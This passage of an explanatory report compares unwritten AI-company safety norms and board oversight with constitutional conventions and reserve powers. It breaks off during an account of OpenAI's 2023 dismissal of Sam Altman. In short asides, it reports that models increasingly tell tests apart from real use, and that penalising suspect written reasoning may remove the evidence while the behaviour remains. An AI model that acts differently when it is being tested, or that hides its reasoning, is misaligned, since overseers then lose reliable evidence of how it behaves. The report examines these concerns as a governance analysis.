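# Unwritten safety norms at AI companies and their boards, and how they hold under commercial pressure

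## What an unwritten safety norm is, and who has the power to keep or break it

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) restrain themselves partly through norms that no court enforces. A norm here is a rule of conduct that people in a role treat as binding, whether or not it is written down. For example, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, tell the board of directors what is coming, and hold back a model that falls short. These norms are called "unwritten" in the same loose sense as Britain's constitution, since much of both is on paper.

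Such a rule usually comes into play when a company is deciding whether to launch a model. Suppose the model is ready and a rival released a comparable one last week, but the team that tests for dangerous abilities wants three more weeks. In most countries, no law determines whether the team gets them. The chief executive can grant the time, refuse it, or release the model to a few customers while testing continues. The outcome depends on what the company did last time, what it has promised and to whom, and whether anyone who objects has the power to affect the decision.

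Four kinds of rule can affect that decision, and they differ in what happens when a company breaks them. A practice is something the company has regularly done without promising to. If it stops, staff may protest or resign and outsiders may complain, but the company can reply that it never promised to continue. A company policy is a text, such as a safety framework, that links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards the company says it will apply. A written policy makes a breach easier to prove, but the company can avoid a breach by amending the text on its own authority, even the day before. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, perhaps made to a government or alongside other companies. No law exists specifically to enforce it, so the company can withdraw it, but it has to do so publicly, and general laws against misleading customers or investors may still apply. Laws are enforced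 by regulators or courts, which can impose penalties. This report covers the first three kinds, and discusses law where legislators have begun to take over a norm.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, finds that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write some of the practices into law. It counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the commitments of the leading laboratories. It concludes that the laboratories' commitments are what currently governs the most capable systems, and that they have the weakest design of the six. The ratings are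 one analyst's, and Rost asks for others to repeat them. Rost's accountability criterion is still useful. It requires that outsiders can observe conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification, and that the body can impose consequences. Publishing test results meets the first condition but not the other two.

### Telling a norm from a habit

Constitutional lawyers use the word "convention" for a norm about the use of power that officials treat as binding but courts do not enforce. The standard example is that the British monarch acts on the advice of ministers. Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional scholar, proposed a test for when a regular practice amounts to a convention, and courts in Canada, India and the United Kingdom have since endorsed it. The test has three questions: what are the precedents, did the people in those precedents believe that a rule bound them, and is there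 a reason for the rule?

Perry and Tucker, in *Top-Down Constitutional Conventions*, explain how precedents, belief and reasons combine to establish a convention. Precedents, together with the belief that one is obliged to follow them, make up a practice, and a strong enough practice can establish a convention by itself. The reason for the convention affects how strong the practice has to be. A single precedent may be enough if the reason is good, but without a good reason even a long string of precedents proves nothing unless it is certain that the people concerned thought they were under an obligation.

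AI developers commonly give successive models rising numbers, but this is a habit rather than a norm, because nobody thinks a company would wrong anyone by switching to names. Publishing a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, has a fair claim to be a norm, even though companies have published some cards late. When a major model appears without one, researchers and journalists ask where it is, and a company that explains the delay concedes that it owed them something. The rule also has a clear purpose, since outsiders have few other ways to learn what the tests found.

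Perry and Tucker find one fault in the test. If a convention arises because people believe it already exists, the first people to believe so must have been mistaken. They replace belief with what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called acceptance. To accept a rule is to act on the basis that one ought to follow it. People show acceptance by criticizing those who break the rule and by being ready to treat such criticism of themselves as fair. This makes AI companies easier to study, because outsiders can read a company's excuses but cannot see what its chief executive believes. A company that shortens its tests and then insists that they were just as rigorous has accepted that it owes rigorous tests, while one that replies that it never promised any has not accepted this.

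A breach of convention can also be lawful. In 1981 Canada's federal government planned to ask the British Parliament to amend the Canadian constitution over the opposition of eight of the ten provinces. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven to two, that the law permitted the request, and by six to three that convention required a substantial degree of provincial consent. It declined to enforce the convention. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference* stresses that the judges still gave conventions great weight, counting them as part of the country's total constitution. AI companies have no body that could issue even an unenforceable ruling that one of them has broken a norm, so staff, rivals, journalists and officials are left to argue over it.

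Constitutional lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can create a convention simply by announcing it, which matters for published safety policies. Aileen McHarg, among others, holds that officials and institutions cannot make binding constitutional rules unilaterally, because conventions depend on practice. Perry and Tucker answer that some can, where an existing convention gives them the authority. For example, a British prime minister can make rules for ministers in the Ministerial Code because those involved accept that prime ministers may do so. A board or chief executive has comparable authority over a company's staff, but nobody has it over the industry. When one developer publishes a safety framework, its effect on the others is closer to what Perry and Tucker call influence. Their example is a group of wealthy people who declare that they will leave most of their money to charity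 and encourage others to do the same. This may lead to a rule among the very rich, but only after enough of them have acted on it.

That leaves a company's promises about its own conduct. Perry and Tucker think conventions sometimes empower institutions to bind themselves, and give relations between governments as an example. It is much less clear whether AI companies share such a convention, so that a public promise still has some force after keeping it becomes expensive.

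### Seven candidate norms

The table below applies Jennings's questions to seven rules that people at AI companies invoke. One rule concerns the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which staff can read for signs of trouble. The entries on acceptance are based on public statements and reactions, and several are open to dispute.

| Candidate norm | Precedents | Do people treat it as binding? | Reason for it | Who professes it, and how firmly |
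|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the board before a major launch | Mostly out of public view | Directors do | Directors cannot supervise a launch they have not heard of | Directors, firmly; executives, mostly by implication |
| Test before release | Many | Yes | Harm after release is hard to undo | Nearly all leading developers; firm on the principle, loose on how long and how deep |
| Publish a system card | Many, some of them late | Mostly | Outsiders have few other ways to learn the results | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as routine; soft on timing |
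| Do not train against a model's written reasoning | Few that outsiders can check | Many safety researchers do | Penalties for suspect reasoning may remove the evidence and leave the behaviour | Safety researchers, as strong advice; companies, less firmly |
| Withhold a model that fails the company's bar | Few | In part | Tests have little point if no result can stop a launch | Developers with safety frameworks; firm in wording, but each can move its own bar |
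| Disclose serious incidents | Scattered | Unclear | Other developers may have the same weakness | Several developers, case by case, with no shared threshold |
| Do not speed up the race | Contested | Weakly | Haste leaves everyone less time for safety work | OpenAI and Anthropic, in early statements; the least firm of the seven |

Every rule in the table has a respectable reason behind it, so having one does little to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Testing before release is the strongest because some of its precedents were a burden to the company. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that reliable testing has become harder, since models more often distinguish a test from real use. A company can therefore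 follow this norm to the letter while learning less from its tests.

The rule about informing the board has hardly any public precedents. The best evidence for it is the reason OpenAI's directors gave for dismissing their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They said he had not been consistently candid with them and had thereby hindered their work (quoted in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen, 2025), which suggests they thought he had broken a rule.

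The rule against speeding up the race has a different weakness, which is that the reason for following it is much stronger for developers as a group than for each of them alone. A company that slows down alone falls behind and may give the world very little extra time, so the case for complying weakens as soon as rivals stop complying. The case for testing depends less on rivals, because a company that finds a fault in its own model benefits whatever the others do.

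### Boards, duties and guardians

In an ordinary American corporation, executives run the business and a board of directors, elected by shareholders, supervises them. The board appoints and dismisses senior managers, approves the budget and decides large strategic questions, including whether to sell the company. Executives would normally decide a launch date. The board can intervene, but only if it knows there is a reason to, so the duty to inform it is very important.

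Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are obligations to act with care and with loyalty to interests other than their own. In a for-profit corporation, they owe these duties to the shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, shows that the law gives directors more freedom to forgo profit than people outside the field often think. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that grants the safety team its three weeks, and records sensible grounds for doing so, runs little legal risk even in an ordinary corporation.

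Directors may feel more constrained than they are. The chapter takes its title from a theory of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments over time. One cause is the threat of takeover. A bidder who expects to earn more by dropping the commitments can offer a higher price, and small shareholders accept because none of them feels responsible for the result. Boards that want to stay in control therefore drop the commitments first. The other cause is that directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, and act on that belief. By Jennings's test, then, the pursuit of profit has a strong claim to be a boardroom norm itself, and safety norms have to compete with it. It has plenty of precedents, and directors feel more bound by it than the law requires.

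Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a legal form that addresses this belief. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its for-profit arm would take the same form, and completed the change in 2025.

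The form permits directors to put safety ahead of revenue but does much less to compel them to. Delaware allows suits over the balancing duty only from stockholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth of them, so a member of the public who thinks a company has betrayed its purpose cannot sue to enforce that duty. When stockholders do sue, the business judgment rule protects the directors' choice of balance. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records wide scepticism among legal scholars about how far the form binds directors, and very little litigation that might settle the question. Some scholars call the form nearly redundant because directors of ordinary companies already have so much freedom.

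A few companies have also added a layer of mission guardians, people placed over the company to protect its mission, who can override or outvote investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money, with the nonprofit's board controlling the whole structure. The directors owed their duties to the charity's purposes, and in general only fellow directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation, and capped their profits at up to a hundred times the investment. On Microsoft's $13 billion, the cap would have taken effect only after $1.3 trillion. Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect a majority of its directors. The guardians' authority at both companies resembles what constitutional lawyers call a reserve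 power, a legal power kept for exceptional use that its holder, by convention, almost never uses on their own judgment.

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable guardian. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, sought more independence from its parent, and its leaders' proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that talks with Google ended in late April 2021. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders believed that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. The same article says that in April, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks had ended and that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Most of the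 board's members were to be senior Google executives. Both accounts are based on one *Wall Street Journal* story, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans.

### How commercial pressure reaches the people who decide

Guardians and benefit corporations reduce shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shareholder power was only part of the problem, because AI companies also depend on employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They want growth, as investors do, but they can put more pressure on the company than most investors can, because it cannot operate without their labour or their computers.

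Fan and Nguyen describe the standard bargain for a start-up, in which venture investors receive board seats and preferred shares in return for their money, often with a veto over certain major decisions. If growth disappoints and the company needs money on worse terms, new investors may also insist on a new board. An executive considering a delay therefore has to think about both the current directors and the people who will price the next funding round. A mission guardian can remove the first concern by keeping investors off the board, but the executive still has to worry about the next round.

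Staff equity creates commercial pressure from inside the company. Employees who hold shares lose money if a delay or a scandal lowers the company's value, and the best of them can find another job within days. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors who had dismissed him gave in. Equity may not have been the staff's only motive, since they also accused the board of undermining the company's mission. A company's dependence on scarce staff can also favour caution, when the people threatening to leave are safety researchers.

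Cloud partners supply the computing power that AI companies need to train and sell their models. Microsoft was both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor, having put in $10 billion within a few months of ChatGPT's debut. A partner in that position can deal directly with the chief executive without having a vote on the board. In November 2023 Microsoft could also influence OpenAI's employees, by assuring them that it had jobs for all of them.

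Customers exert more diffuse pressure, through revenue and the habits a product creates. ChatGPT drew more than a hundred million users in its first two months, and Bengio and colleagues now put weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million or more. A company with that many customers employs people to keep them, and those people attend the same launch meetings as the safety team. Outsiders can't easily tell how often they prevail in those meetings.

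A rival's release can put pressure on a decision maker without any contract or vote behind it, and so can a false rumour of a release. According to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Mallaby thinks the incentives for gradual release gave way once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told him "This is wartime", and said OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. This is one author's reconstruction at second hand, but it fits the evidence that the norm against speeding up the race is weak, since fear that a competitor would move first was enough to override it.

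Google's response took longer and changed more of the organisation. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, writes that the company had reoriented itself to release AI products faster, and that Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, had lost interest in that side of the work. Two people familiar with his thinking said that nobody had forced him out. One Google executive said people inside the company felt the change would help speed up AI development.

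## Reserve powers in constitutional systems: five times the convention was tested

A bill that has passed both Houses of the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. No statute obliges the monarch to assent or limits the grounds for refusing, but by convention the monarch always assents. The last refusal came in March 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. Her ministers advised her to refuse because a French fleet was carrying the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne toward the Scottish coast, and they feared that the militia would join him. Because she acted on their advice, even that precedent doesn't support a monarch who wants to overrule the government.

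The legal power can be so much wider than its accepted use because law determines whether an act is valid, while convention determines whether it is proper. If the king refused assent, the bill would not become law, and no court would order him to sign. But he would be breaching convention. His ministers would probably resign, nobody else could form a government with the support of the House of Commons, and political debate would turn to the future of the monarchy. Few conventions are as secure by Jennings's test of precedents, belief and reasons, but Jennings did not think this one absolute. In *Cabinet Government* he argued that a monarch could justifiably refuse to go along with a policy that subverted the democratic basis of the constitution, such as needlessly prolonging the life of Parliament.

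Apart from that remote emergency, the monarch can only talk to ministers. Walter Bagehot's *The English Constitution*, published as a book in 1867, lists three rights of a constitutional monarch: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Bagehot, who edited *The Economist*, thought a sensible king would want no others. A king who conceded from the start that the decision was the minister's could state his objections frankly. The minister might still go ahead, but with a troubled mind. After a long reign, the king would also know more about past decisions than most of his ministers.

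Monarchs adopted Bagehot's definition of the monarchy, although he had no authority to define it. According to Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*, the future George V copied out the three rights in 1894 while reading the book with a Cambridge tutor, and Elizabeth II was still exercising them a century later at her weekly audiences with John Major. The right to warn works well for a monarch because a minister who dislikes the warning cannot dismiss the monarch, a protection that the monarch's representatives overseas have never had.

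### Canada, 1926: Byng refuses an election

The British North America Act of 1867 let Canada's governor general, who represents the Crown, dissolve the House of Commons before its five-year term ended. By convention, governors general did so when the prime minister asked. In 1926, the two sides disagreed about whether that convention had an exception.

In the October 1925 election, Arthur Meighen's Conservatives won more seats than Prime Minister William Lyon Mackenzie King's Liberals, but not a majority. King stayed in office with the support of the smaller Progressive party. By June 1926 he had lost much of that support over a scandal in the customs department, and the House was debating a motion of censure. Before it could vote, King asked the governor general, Lord Byng, to dissolve Parliament. Byng refused, and King resigned.

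King believed that a governor general had to accept a prime minister's advice on dissolution, and noted that no British monarch had refused such a request for a hundred years. Byng believed that he could refuse if someone else might be able to govern with the existing House. The last election had been only eight months earlier, and he thought it wrong for a prime minister to escape a vote of censure by dissolving the House before it could vote. He also understood King to have agreed, after the 1925 election, that Meighen should have a chance to govern if the Liberals failed, which King denied.

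Byng's position depended on Meighen being able to govern, but within days Meighen's government lost in the House by one vote. Meighen then asked for a dissolution, and Byng granted it after refusing King's request for one. Even if Byng's reasons were sound, this made him look partisan. King campaigned against what he called interference by a British-appointed governor and won the September election. Politicians treated the result as a verdict on the convention, although voters were also choosing between the parties on tariffs and the scandal.

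The legal power survived unchanged, and no governor general has since refused a Canadian prime minister a dissolution. Byng's exception has also survived, at least in the provinces. In 2017 British Columbia's lieutenant governor, Judith Guichon, refused Premier Christy Clark an election seven weeks after the previous one and invited the opposition leader, John Horgan, to form a government. Guichon acted on the same principle as Byng, but she was right that the alternative government would hold, and it lasted more than three years. Her decision caused much less lasting controversy than his.

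### Australia, 1975: Kerr dismisses Whitlam

Under section 64 of Australia's constitution, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General". Read literally, those words let the governor-general dismiss a government for any reason. But by convention, the governor-general acts on the advice of the prime minister, the person who commands a majority in the House of Representatives.

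In 1975 Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the House of Representatives but did not control the Senate. On 16 October the Senate, under pressure from the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, deferred the bills that granted supply, the money a government needs from Parliament to keep operating. Section 53 of the constitution barred the Senate from amending such bills but not from blocking them. Whitlam argued that convention forbade it to block them. An earlier breach of a different convention had made the deferral possible. When a senator died or resigned, the state parliament was expected to choose a replacement from the same party. New South Wales and Queensland had both broken this convention that year, and the Queensland appointment gave the opposition the one-vote margin it needed.

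Whitlam believed that a prime minister with a lower-house majority was entitled to govern, and that the opposition senators would give way before the money ran out around the end of November. Fraser believed that a government unable to obtain supply had to resign or call a general election. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, came to agree with Fraser. He consulted the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, who advised in writing that Kerr had the authority to dismiss the government.

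On 11 November Whitlam went to see Kerr to ask for an election for half the Senate. Kerr dismissed him and appointed Fraser as caretaker prime minister, on condition that Fraser obtain supply and advise a general election. The Senate passed the money bills that afternoon. The House of Representatives then voted no confidence in Fraser by 64 to 54, but Kerr dissolved both houses without first seeing the Speaker, who had come to report the vote. Fraser won the December election by a very large majority. As in Canada, the voters settled who would govern, but Australians have argued ever since about whether Kerr was entitled to force the election.

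### The problem of warning

Much of that argument concerns Kerr's silence. He had not told Whitlam that he was considering dismissing him or that a deadline was approaching. By Bagehot's account, the Crown's representative should have warned the prime minister.

Kerr risked losing his own position if he warned Whitlam, because governors-general had no fixed term and the Queen appointed and removed them on the Australian prime minister's advice. Whitlam could ask her to replace him with someone more compliant. At a dinner in October, Whitlam made a remark, apparently as a joke, about which of them would dismiss the other first, and Kerr took it seriously. Kerr had also raised the possibility of his recall with the Palace. In a reply that the National Archives of Australia released in 2020, the Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, assured Kerr that the Queen would be most unhappy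 with such a request, but added that she would in the end have to follow her prime minister's advice.

Kerr's defenders argue that warning Whitlam could have produced the worst outcome. The one official able to end the deadlock would have been dismissed, the money would still have been running out, and the Queen would have had to take part in an Australian party dispute. They add that a warning would have achieved little, because Whitlam had often said publicly that he would not call a general election.

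His critics reply that Whitlam had said this while assuming that the governor-general would act only on his advice. If Kerr had warned him that the alternative was dismissal, Whitlam might have called the election himself and fought it from office. Sir Anthony Mason, a High Court judge whom Kerr had also consulted, disclosed in 2012 that he had told Kerr to warn Whitlam. Fraser, the leader of the opposition, later claimed that Kerr had telephoned him on the morning of the dismissal to check whether he would accept the terms of a caretaker appointment. Kerr denied it, but if Fraser's account is right, he had more notice of the decision than Whitlam did.

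The critics have the stronger argument about fairness, but Kerr still risked being removed if he warned Whitlam. Having to defend such a move to the voters as a way of avoiding an election might have deterred Whitlam, but Kerr could not count on that. An earlier Australian case suggests that the real fault lay in the terms of Kerr's appointment. In 1932 the governor of New South Wales, Sir Philip Game, believed that the premier, Jack Lang, was breaking federal law. He wrote to Lang about it, asked him to resign, and dismissed him only after he refused. State governors at that time held office on the advice of British ministers, so Game could warn Lang without the risk of quick removal that Kerr had reason to fear.

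Section 64 has not changed since 1975, so convention still governs the power of dismissal, and no governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since. In 1977, however, Australians voted to amend section 15 of the constitution so that a state filling a vacant Senate seat must choose a member of the departed senator's party. The amendment turned into law a convention whose breach had helped to cause the crisis.

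### Luxembourg, 2008: a refusal on grounds of conscience

Under Article 34 of Luxembourg's constitution, the grand duke sanctioned (approved) and promulgated (formally declared to be law) the laws passed by the Chamber of Deputies. By convention, he approved whatever the Chamber had passed.

In December 2008, as a bill to permit euthanasia approached its final vote, Grand Duke Henri told the prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, that his conscience would not let him approve it. He wanted to avoid giving this bill his personal approval, and did not claim that convention allowed a grand duke to veto laws he disliked. Juncker and his party also opposed the bill, but Juncker held that a law passed by parliament had to come into force.

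Juncker solved the problem by changing the grand duke's role. In March 2009 the Chamber amended Article 34 to remove the word "sanctions", so the grand duke now only promulgates laws and no longer has the power to approve them. Henri cooperated and kept his throne, and the euthanasia law followed within days. He had risked little by giving his government clear notice of what he would do, since no prime minister could have him replaced.

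Belgium had handled a similar refusal differently in 1990, when King Baudouin would not sign a law permitting abortion. With his agreement, ministers declared him temporarily unable to reign, signed the law themselves, and had Parliament restore him within two days. This respected the king's conscience but left the monarch's power in place, so the same problem could recur. Luxembourg's Chamber could settle the matter permanently because hardly anyone there saw a use for the grand duke's approval. The power to dismiss a government is harder to give up, since Australians who condemned Kerr for using it could still imagine a prime minister whom somebody would need to remove.

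### What courts do with conventions

Elections or legislatures settled all three of these disputes. Courts took little part, because judges in the British tradition do not enforce conventions. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Constitutional Amendment References 1981* (1981), also known as the *Patriation Reference*, gives the fullest explanation of why. The provinces that opposed the federal government's plan to amend the constitution argued that long observance had turned the convention requiring their consent into law. The Court rejected the idea that a convention can become law in this way.

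The court considered legal enforcement inconsistent with the way conventions arise, which is through a long course of mutual recognition among politicians. A court can restrain a breach of law or declare the act void. Someone who breaks a convention risks defeat, loss of office or public anger, penalties left to other politicians and the electorate.

A court's recognition of a convention can still change what politicians do. Lederman, a constitutional scholar at Queen's University in Ontario, noted that on 5 November 1981, less than six weeks after the judgment, nine provincial governments agreed with the federal government on a procedure for future amendments and a charter of rights. The new constitution came into force on 17 April 1982. Quebec never agreed. It returned to the Supreme Court to argue that convention gave it its own veto, and lost because it could not show that the other governments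 had accepted such a rule.

The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in January 2017, in a case about whether the government needed Parliament's authority to begin leaving the European Union. One question concerned the Sewel convention, under which the British Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislature. Lord Sewel, a minister, had told the House of Lords in 1998 that he expected such a convention to arise, and the UK and devolved governments set it out in a memorandum in 2001. The Scotland Act 2016 then put it into statute, stating that "it is recognised" that Parliament "will not normally" legislate without consent.

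The judges still declined to enforce it. They held that Parliament would have used different words to create a legal rule, and that it had meant to entrench the convention as a convention. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) records that the court, which split on the main question, was unanimous on devolution. The majority wrote that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions; they are merely observers". Judges may take notice of a convention when it bears on a legal question. In the 1970s, for instance, an English judge relied on the convention of collective cabinet responsibility in deciding whether a former minister's diaries were confidential. But judges may not rule on how far a convention extends or whether someone has broken it. Double Aspect's *Too Conventional* (2017), a legal blog post, criticises the majority for giving very little explanation of why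 the barrier between law and politics should be so hard to cross.

Writing a convention into law can leave it as weak as before. Under a clause in the Scotland Act, the British Parliament will "not normally" legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. In 2018 the British Parliament passed a law on withdrawal from the EU after the Scottish Parliament had refused consent, and the clause gave the Scottish Parliament no remedy. The wording of a rule matters more than whether it is enacted, because words like "normally" leave the decision with whoever had it before.

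### United Kingdom, 2019: proroguing Parliament

Two years later the same court declared a prorogation of Parliament void, although many lawyers had thought that only convention restrained the power to prorogue. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and most unfinished bills lapse. Until the next session opens, neither House can debate or pass laws, and members cannot question ministers. The legal power belongs to the Crown, and for more than a century the monarch had used it as a formality whenever the government asked, usually for a few days before a new session.

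On 28 August 2019 the Queen, on the advice of the prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered that Parliament be prorogued, or suspended, from a date between 9 and 12 September until 14 October. The United Kingdom was due to leave the EU on 31 October, with or without an agreement on terms. Johnson told his cabinet that the decision had nothing to do with Brexit and that a new government needed a new legislative programme. An official had advised him in a memorandum that prorogations usually lasted under ten days and this one could last 34, though many of those days fell in the usual break for party conferences. In the margin Johnson dismissed the whole September sitting as a "rigmarole". His opponents believed that he wanted to stop Parliament from blocking a departure without an agreement.

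The usual political checks could not work here. All sides in the litigation assumed that convention obliged the Queen to accept the advice to prorogue Parliament, and the judges expressed no view on that. If so, she held the legal power but could not refuse to use it. Ministers ordinarily answer to Parliament, but Parliament cannot sit while it is prorogued. Scottish judges held the prorogation unlawful because its purpose was to obstruct scrutiny, while the High Court in London held that it was a political matter that courts had no legal standard to judge.

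In *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), eleven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government without claiming to enforce a convention. They distinguished between how far a Crown power extends and whether it has been used properly within its limits. Some uses of such powers are too political for courts to review, but the extent of a power is always a question of law. English judges have ruled on that question since at least 1611, when they held that the king had only the powers the law allowed him.

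To find the limit, the judges relied on two legal principles. Parliamentary sovereignty makes Parliament's statutes the highest form of law. That principle would mean little if a government could close Parliament for as long as it liked. Parliamentary accountability requires ministers to explain and defend their conduct to Parliament, which they cannot do while it is shut. The court concluded that a prorogation is unlawful if, without reasonable justification, it has the effect of frustrating or preventing Parliament's constitutional functions. Because this test depends on effects and reasons, the judges did not have to determine Johnson's motive.

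The test was fairly simple to apply. The prorogation removed five of a possible eight weeks between the summer recess and exit day, just before a fundamental constitutional change. Sir John Major, a former prime minister, gave evidence that preparing a legislative programme typically took four to six days and that he had never known a government need five weeks. The government did not contradict him, and its documents gave no reason for the length. The court held that the advice was unlawful and the resulting order void, so Parliament had not been prorogued. The House of Commons met the next day.

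Sirota (2021), in *The Case of Prorogations and the Political Constitution*, rejects this description of the ruling. He argues that the judges enforced what they saw as a convention sharply limiting prorogation, a radical departure from the long-held position that courts leave conventions alone. The judgment gives him some support, because the judges said that the short prorogation "normal in modern practice" would hardly ever need further justification, and so used established practice to help decide what counted as excessive. But they did not treat a departure from practice as unlawful in itself. A long prorogation with a good reason would pass their test, and one that stopped Parliament from functioning without any reason would fail it whatever the precedents were. The court's account is more convincing, although it still shows that a court determined to protect a principle can sometimes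 find law where earlier lawyers had seen only convention.

The Crown can still prorogue Parliament, and Johnson's government used the power again in October, for less than a week. The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 restored the Crown's separate power to dissolve Parliament for an election and barred courts from questioning its use, but did not extend that bar to prorogation.

### The United States, 1940 to 1951: from tradition to amendment

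Article II of the American constitution originally set the president's term at four years and placed no limit on re-election. George Washington retired after two terms, in 1797, more because he was tired of office than on principle. Ten years later, Thomas Jefferson declined on principle to seek a third term, warning that without a customary limit the presidency could become an office for life. Later presidents followed their example. In 1875 the House of Representatives resolved, with only 18 votes against, that any departure from the tradition would be unwise, unpatriotic and dangerous to free institutions.

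Two former presidents tested the two-term tradition. Ulysses Grant sought a third nomination in 1880, and his party refused him. Theodore Roosevelt ran for a further term in 1912, after a break of four years, and lost. His opponents used the tradition against him. People with votes enforced it both times, party convention delegates in 1880 and the electorate in 1912.

In 1940 American voters declined to enforce the convention that presidents serve no more than two terms. Franklin Roosevelt sought a third consecutive term, which no law prohibited, while Germany was overrunning western Europe. His supporters argued that an experienced president mattered more than a custom. His opponent, Wendell Willkie, campaigned against a third term and lost heavily. Roosevelt won a fourth term in 1944 and died the following April.

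Republicans won control of Congress in the 1946 elections, and in March 1947 Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Every Republican who voted supported it, along with a minority of Democrats, many of them southerners who had turned against Roosevelt's programme. Some supporters were objecting to Roosevelt as much as to third terms. The states completed ratification in February 1951.

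Codification made the two-term rule more certain but removed the discretion that voters had used in 1940. They can no longer elect a president to a third term, even in wartime. The argument has also shifted to the wording of the amendment, which limits how often a person may be elected. Constitutional lawyers still dispute whether someone who has won twice could return to the presidency by another route, such as succeeding from the vice-presidency.

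## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night he had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The dismissal is the best-documented case of people charged with guarding a company's mission using their power against its chief executive, partly because most of those involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

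The nonprofit controlled the company, so its directors had the legal power to replace the chief executive, and investors had no vote. The board had six members that month. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever joined the three outside directors to form a majority.

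McCauley testified that this structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that it also depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, said a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

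### The accusations against Altman

The best-known accusation concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024). She repeated the claim under oath in 2026. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, partly supported Toner's account. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports her testimony that the board had voiced extreme concern about a release without adequate communication. Zilis has four children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness.

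Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and few people there expected it to get much attention. Those low expectations may explain why nobody thought to tell the directors, but they aren't evidence that the directors were told.

More serious accusations concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed models before release. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Altman had told the directors in the winter of 2022 that this body had approved three contentious features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint body's approval, and the directors heard about it from an employee. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety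 record under the microscope* (2026) counts the Indian release among the red flags that led to the dismissal. But Microsoft ran that test, so the complaint against Altman can only be that he failed to tell the board.

The third dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the joint review. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

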